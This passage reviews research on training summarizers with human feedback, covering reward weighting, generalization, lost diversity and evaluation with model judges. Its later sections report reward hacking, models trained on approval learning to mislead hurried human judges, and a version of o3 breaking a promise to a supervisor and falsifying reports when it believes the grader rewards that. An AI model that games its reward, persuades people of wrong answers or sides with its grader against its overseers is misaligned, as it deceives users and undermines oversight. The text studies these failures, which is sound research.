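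*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which tests whether answers are true rather than whether a source supports them, shows how much the reward's terms and weights matter. A reward for accuracy alone raised the share of correct claims by 24.7 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the accuracy gain and raised the win rate to 54.4%. Putting a much heavier weight on detail lowered the win rate to 45.7%. The relevance term also has to be strong enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward whose factuality term dominated its relevance term, and found that the reward rose as answers included more true statements that didn't address the question.

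A developer can also apply a weighted sum after the policy has written its summaries. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had a model write several summaries, scored each sentence for coverage and factuality, and assembled a new summary from the best sentences that didn't repeat each other. For one model's summaries of groups of news articles, the MiniCheck score rose from 63 to 85. In a blind evaluation, people rated the assembled summaries higher on consistency and relevance but slightly lower on coherence, which is unsurprising because the sentences came from different texts. The policy can't learn to exploit the scores because it doesn't train on them, but selection can still favor sentences with scores that are too high.

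**A threshold** treats consistency as a requirement. Once a summary passes, a higher consistency score adds no reward, so further copying brings no advantage and preference decides among the summaries that pass. In the example, the threshold excludes A for its invented refusal, and preference then rejects C for saying nothing useful. The result depends on the cutoff. At 0.5 A would win, and at 0.97 only C would pass. The entailment model in Roit's experiment passed 95% of summaries when people accepted 57%, so a developer would have to set the cutoff by checking human judgments instead of relying on the metric's probability alone. A threshold also gives a policy little guidance if nearly everything it writes falls below the cutoff.

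**Separate rewards** make it possible to track each quality during training. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of using separate rewards for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency. One rewards whichever quality currently scores lowest, as in the last row of the table. The other computes an update for each quality and, where two updates conflict, removes the conflicting part. The 2018 system avoided choosing weights by alternating between rewards from one batch of training examples to the next.

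Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, explain why combining rewards with fixed weights causes problems even when every reward is valid. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 on correctness and 0 on citations gets the same total as one with the scores reversed, so the policy improves whichever is easier. On a set of open-ended questions, equal weights raised a Llama model's citation score from 39 to 72 while its correctness fell from 22 to 15. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more to a reward that lags, fluctuates or stops improving. This raised the citation score to 77 and correctness to 65. The evaluation measured the same two qualities as the training rewards, so the size of the correctness gain should be checked independently.

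One could also use Ye's filter and keep only the pairs on which preference and consistency agree. In this example, that would leave nothing to train on, because preference ranks the summaries A, B, C and consistency ranks them C, B, A. The signals would agree on a pair only if the policy also wrote a better summary, such as A without the false refusal. With preference 1.1 and consistency 0.97, that summary would beat A and B on both signals. The choice of rule therefore matters most when good summaries are rare among the policy's outputs.

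### What the narrower reward buys

A consistency reward is easier to audit than a preference reward because anyone with the source can check whether it supports a statement. Through such checks, Roit and colleagues discovered that their metric greatly overestimated consistency and learned which errors it missed. When a preference reward scores summary A above summary B, a developer has no similar fact to check and can only ask more people, who may disagree.

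The evidence that consistency rewards work is strongest for XSUM, where people confirmed a large gain and the supervised baseline had plenty of errors to remove. On TL;DR, the gains are smaller and come from automatic metrics alone. Training on consistency metrics did correct some of what preference training missed, mainly by making models cautious about details, but it could not teach them which details the reader needs. In the rent example, the $900 and the fear of losing a friend matter only because the person asked for help with them, and a metric that checks whether the source supports the summary does not reward mentioning either one. A consistency score is therefore more useful as a check on a preference reward than as a replacement for it, provided that people or a different metric judge the result.

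## How far the conclusions hold beyond short summaries

Almost all TL;DR results come from summaries of a few dozen words, judged by people who could see the source. Other experiments change one or more of these conditions, and the smallest change is to the kind of source.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

OpenAI tested its Reddit-trained policies on CNN/DM articles with no further training. Labelers rated the 6.7B feedback policy's summaries almost as highly as those of a 6.7B model trained on the CNN/DM highlights, although the policy's were about half as long.

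The reward models also generalized to news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that the 6.7B model agreed with labelers' preferences 66.5% of the time and the 1.3B model 62.4%, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. By the same calculation as for TL;DR, a model that always predicted the majority's choice could match up to 79% of individual labels.

The paper concludes that feedback models "generalize much better to new domains than supervised models". That could mean that the feedback policy still writes better news summaries than the supervised model, or that its quality drops less when it moves to news. The ratings support the first meaning, but OpenAI did not test the second separately.

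### A replication with open models

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* rebuilt the procedure with Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size from four random seeds. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3B policy that OpenAI had released. The reward models also improved with size, from an average accuracy of 62.8% at 1B to 68.9% at 6.9B, and their accuracy on news summaries was almost identical, at 62.7% and 68.6%.

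Two of the 1B runs failed, although they used the same KL coefficient as OpenAI's main runs. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, compared with 14 for OpenAI's larger policy. They earned more reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. These policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

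The researchers also had to reconstruct details that the 2020 paper left out. They noticed that OpenAI's released policy always finished its summaries within 48 tokens, and they suspect OpenAI gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that reached the limit without ending. If so, the length of the summaries reflected a hand-written penalty as well as the labelers' preferences.

The 6.9B reward model was most accurate where labelers were most certain, as it should be. It was 79.5% accurate on comparisons that labelers had marked 1 for confidence, only about 58% on those marked 4 or 6, and 76.5% on those marked 9. OpenAI's scale ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, so 1 and 9 both mean that the labeler was sure, although the paper describes 1 as very low confidence. The result puzzled OpenAI's researchers.

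The replication used OpenAI's posts and comparisons, so it confirms that the training works with other models and code. It can't show whether new labelers with new instructions would have taught the reward model the same things.

### Better summaries, less variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) separated the two meanings of "generalize better". They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TL;DR in three ways: by imitation, by reinforcement learning, and by imitation with a reward model then choosing the best of 16 samples. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts and news articles with the reference summaries.

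Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by reinforcement learning and then imitation. But all three lost about the same amount of performance when moved from Reddit to news. The methods that used feedback kept their lead, but they were no more robust to the change of source. This partly settles the disagreement among the NeurIPS reviewers, one of whom had read OpenAI's result as a sign that preferences transfer better than supervised examples.

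The best-of-16 result also suggests that the loss comes from the supervised model, which writes the summaries, rather than the reward model, which can only choose among them. If both had become worse on news, the best-of-16 system should have lost more than the supervised model alone, but it didn't. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and labelers also agree less about news summaries. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the whole loss came from the supervised model.

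Kirk and colleagues also examined how varied each model's summaries were, which OpenAI had not done. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and in meaning. On both measures, the policy trained by reinforcement learning gave much less varied summaries of the same post than the supervised model did. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. A third measure, which counted contradictions between summaries, showed no clear difference.

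Some loss of variety follows from the objective. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to write any of ten summaries of a post, whose rewards are 0.1 apart. Two samples from the baseline are the same summary 10% of the time. With the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0.05, each step down in reward makes a summary $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times less likely under the ideal policy. If $q = e^{-0.1/\beta}$ is the ratio between neighbors, the chance that two samples are the same is approximately

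$$\sum_k p_k^2 \approx \frac{1-q}{1+q},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th best summary. This gives 76% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 46% at $\beta = 0.1$. By this reasoning, a stronger KL penalty should restore variety.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, however, the summaries of each post became both worse and less varied. Something in the training process, not just the objective, must therefore be narrowing the output, but they did not identify what.

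OpenAI's evaluation would not have revealed this loss of variety, because its labelers saw only one summary of each post from each policy, generated at temperature zero, which removes randomness from sampling. The loss doesn't matter to a reader who wants one good summary, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants ten story ideas or a wide range of attacks to test a system's safety.

### When the judge can't read everything

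A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute or two, but reading a novel to judge one summary takes days. OpenAI's 2021 paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* dealt with this by dividing the task. A model based on GPT-3 summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Labelers could judge each summary by reading only the passage or earlier summaries it was based on.

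Splitting book summarization into steps made training practical but did not produce consistently good summaries. People who had read the whole book rated only about 5% of the final summaries at or above the average quality of human-written ones. Errors can build up across steps even if each step looks acceptable. For example, if each step keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail survives four steps only 66% of the time. A labeler who sees only the third step can't know what the first one left out.

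Another approach keeps the task whole and gives the human evaluator help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The criticisms also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. The researchers also found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they didn't describe in their criticisms.

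A modest gain of this kind can matter for reward learning. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, 51% of labelers chose a summary with an invented detail when one in five noticed the error. If criticisms helped three in ten notice it, the share choosing that summary would fall to 48%, and the reward model would learn to prefer the accurate version. Both the books experiment and the critiques experiment still had a source that could settle whether a statement was supported, even if it was hard to consult.

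### From summaries to instructions

Most requests to a chatbot don't come with a source text. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the same three stages to a wide range of written requests. Labelers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

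The result resembles the one on TL;DR, where a small model trained on feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. But the larger model on TL;DR had been trained to write summaries, whereas the original GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. The comparison therefore shows how useful the whole procedure was, but is weaker evidence about how feedback compares with imitation.

Labelers on the new task agreed with each other about 73% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which OpenAI's researchers had agreed about TL;DR summaries. But the disagreements may differ in kind. People who disagree about a summary can settle at least the factual part by rereading the post, but they have no comparable reference when they disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or whether the model should have refused.

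Stiennon and colleagues thought it was fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they anticipated that researchers' own labels would often be the wrong standard for tasks on which people disagree about the right behavior. For those tasks, they argued, developers should hire labelers from the groups that the system affects and let them help define the goal.

The evidence for generalization is slightly better for instructions than for summaries. Kirk and colleagues tested 7B models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. On a moderately different set of requests, performance dropped by about the same amount for the models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. On requests that combined several steps, which were further from the training data, the reinforcement-learning model's performance dropped much less. This suggests that feedback helps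 most when users ask for things the developers did not anticipate, although the evidence comes from one family of models and relies on GPT-4's judgments.

The methods also ranked differently on the two tasks, with reinforcement learning beating best-of-16 on instructions but losing to it on summaries. Kirk and colleagues did not look into why, but the reversal is a reason not to choose a training method for chatbots by its results on TL;DR.

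### Wrong answers that convince

Training a model on people's approval could teach it to be convincing instead of correct when people can't easily check its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct results, so the researchers could check whether the answers and programs people approved were correct.

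For the questions, the reward came either from general chatbot preferences or from judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, it was a stand-in for a hurried human check, namely whether the code passed the two easiest tests. People then judged the models before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings:

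| | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, people who had the story and an argument in front of them were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

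The experiment has a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the opening of each story during training, less than a tenth of an average one. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from that much text. The reward model was given none of the story, so its rewards could depend on whether an argument sounded right but could not be based on whether the story supported it.

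Their post, published on ICLR Blogposts, describes a partial repair. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The new language model or the added reasoning therefore explains part of the difference. They repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors were.

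Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that this experiment measures how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. The original result is still informative about cases where neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the facts. In those cases, persuasion is almost the only thing left to improve, and people in a hurry don't reliably catch it.

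The TL;DR posts had at most 512 tokens, so the policy, the reward model and the labeler could all read the whole source. The policy could earn more reward by including more of the story correctly. Its improvement under these conditions is weak evidence about a model that answers from a document its grader never sees.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model might also learn to represent whatever scores its output and act on its beliefs about what will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does this. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

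The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, describing a world where the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. The conflict between the grader and the leadership matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that its users want the same thing, and follow the grader to please them.

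Let $p_G$ be how often a behavior appears in the copy that believes the grader wants it and the developer wants the opposite. Let $p_D$ be how often it appears in the copy that believes the reverse. The researchers compare the two rates as log odds:

$$g = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}.$$

A positive $g$ means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

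| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task done | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on who it thought wanted honesty. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tried harmless conflicts, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to favor the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The growth was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests, and the researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents favored one authority. The evidence that the tendency grew in this run is still strong, but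 the size of the effect depends on the task.

OpenAI's summarizers could not have shown a model learning to work out what its grader rewards. One fixed reward model scored every summary in a run, on one task, so the policy had nothing to gain from working this out. Training could simply make the rewarded features more likely. The policy that ended its summaries with "pls halp" did not need a concept of a reward model to do this. Tracking the grader helps when a model meets many tasks with different graders and can find clues about each, as o3 did in training on code with visible tests.

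Even if a summarizer had represented its grader, the experiment could not have detected it. A policy that writes high-scoring summaries out of habit would produce the same 40 tokens as one that aims for the reward. The summarizers produced no written reasoning, and nobody changed the summarizers' beliefs about the grader to see whether their output changed. The TL;DR experiments are therefore good evidence about errors in a learned reward, but not about whether a more capable model would knowingly exploit those errors.

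### TL;DR as a test bed

Researchers still use TL;DR to test new training methods because the data are public, the summaries are short enough that training takes little compute, and, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* notes, a bad summary is easier to recognize than a bad answer to a general instruction. Unlike in 2020, the judges in these experiments are usually language models rather than people.

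The policies are often small and old. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, limits summaries to 50 tokens and uses GPT-4 as the judge. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a Pythia model of the same size, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The judge may be several generations newer than the model it grades.

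The choice of judge can decide whether a policy seems to beat the human summaries. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method called SignCert-PO and had three different models judge the same 1B policies:

| Method | Skywork reward model | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | – | 25.1% |
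| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 78.5% | 43.7% |

The new method ranks first under all three judges, so its lead over the other methods is fairly secure in this setting. But its policies beat the references under only two of them and lose under the third. One judge, the Skywork model, also labeled the data used to train the policies' rewards, so its scores may be biased in their favor.

A method's lead over others may also depend on model size. With a 6.9B policy, the same paper reports 89.0% for SignCert-PO and 87.3% for Dr.GRPO, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The gap was 50 points at 1B but less than two at 6.9B, measured in a single run. The two experiments took their training labels from different models, so size may not be the only cause. Even so, the 1B results alone would greatly overstate the method's lead on the larger model.

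Training and evaluation can also overlap in less obvious ways. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, look for training comparisons that led to a policy's bad summaries and then train the reward model to unlearn them. An existing reward model, whose training data included OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, picks out the bad summaries and later judges the improvement. By this model's judgments, a 7B Llama policy trained with PPO raised its win rate over the supervised model from 63.6% to 75.2%. By the judgments of GPT-4, which had no part in choosing the summaries, the win rate rose from 68.4% to 72.5%, about a third as much.

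Small samples add further uncertainty. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) has GPT-4o compare summaries of 50 random posts and repeats this five times. If all 250 comparisons are independent, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The sample is large enough to detect a large improvement but too small to rank methods a few points apart.

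Some papers use model judges more carefully. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows GPT-5.1 each pair in both orders, so that a preference for whichever summary comes first can't favor one method. This doesn't remove any bias toward longer or more confident summaries. Reward models that agree with human choices may also still disagree with a model judge. In the replication with Pythia, the 1B reward models predicted people's choices 63% of the time but agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is below chance.

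A good result on TL;DR therefore supports only the claim that, under a given judge, a method optimizes preferences over short summaries better than the alternatives the researchers tried. For example, *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports that its method beat the references 68.1% of the time, compared with 61.2% for DPO and 57.3% for PPO, with GPT-4 as the judge and 2.8B Pythia models. The 11-point lead over PPO is evidence about optimization, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the summaries or whether the summaries are more faithful. Ye and colleagues found on the same dataset that training can raise factual consistency while the judged win rate falls.

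### The conditions that helped

Summarization made reward learning unusually easy to study, and real uses often lack several of the conditions that helped. A person who asks a chatbot for legal advice may have no source to check, may receive several pages, and may suffer real harm from one wrong sentence. The table lists these conditions separately. The row on stakes is based only on reasoning, because none of these experiments varied how much harm an error would cause.

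| Condition in the TL;DR experiments | What changes without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Source at hand.** Labeler, reward model and policy could all read the whole post. | The reward can favor answers that merely sound supported, and people accept more of them. | The question-answering experiment of Wen and colleagues, where the reward model saw no story |
| **Short output.** Summaries had fewer than 48 tokens. | One judgment has to cover many statements, judges skip or divide the work, and length itself becomes easier to exploit. | OpenAI's book summaries, and the length effects in dialogue and question answering |
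| **One agreed criterion.** Researchers defined a good summary and trained labelers to apply that definition. | Disagreement reflects different values as well as mistakes, and somebody has to choose whose judgment counts. | The caution of Stiennon and colleagues about using researchers' labels for more complex goals |
| **Low stakes.** An inaccurate summary of a stranger's post did little harm. | A rare serious error can outweigh a high average win rate, so preference rates are no longer an adequate test. | None from these experiments |
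| **Weak policy.** The models wrote 40 tokens for one fixed reward model and had no use for a theory of their grader. | A model can act on what it believes the grader wants, and good behavior may last only as long as that belief. | The late version of o3 tested by Højmark and colleagues |
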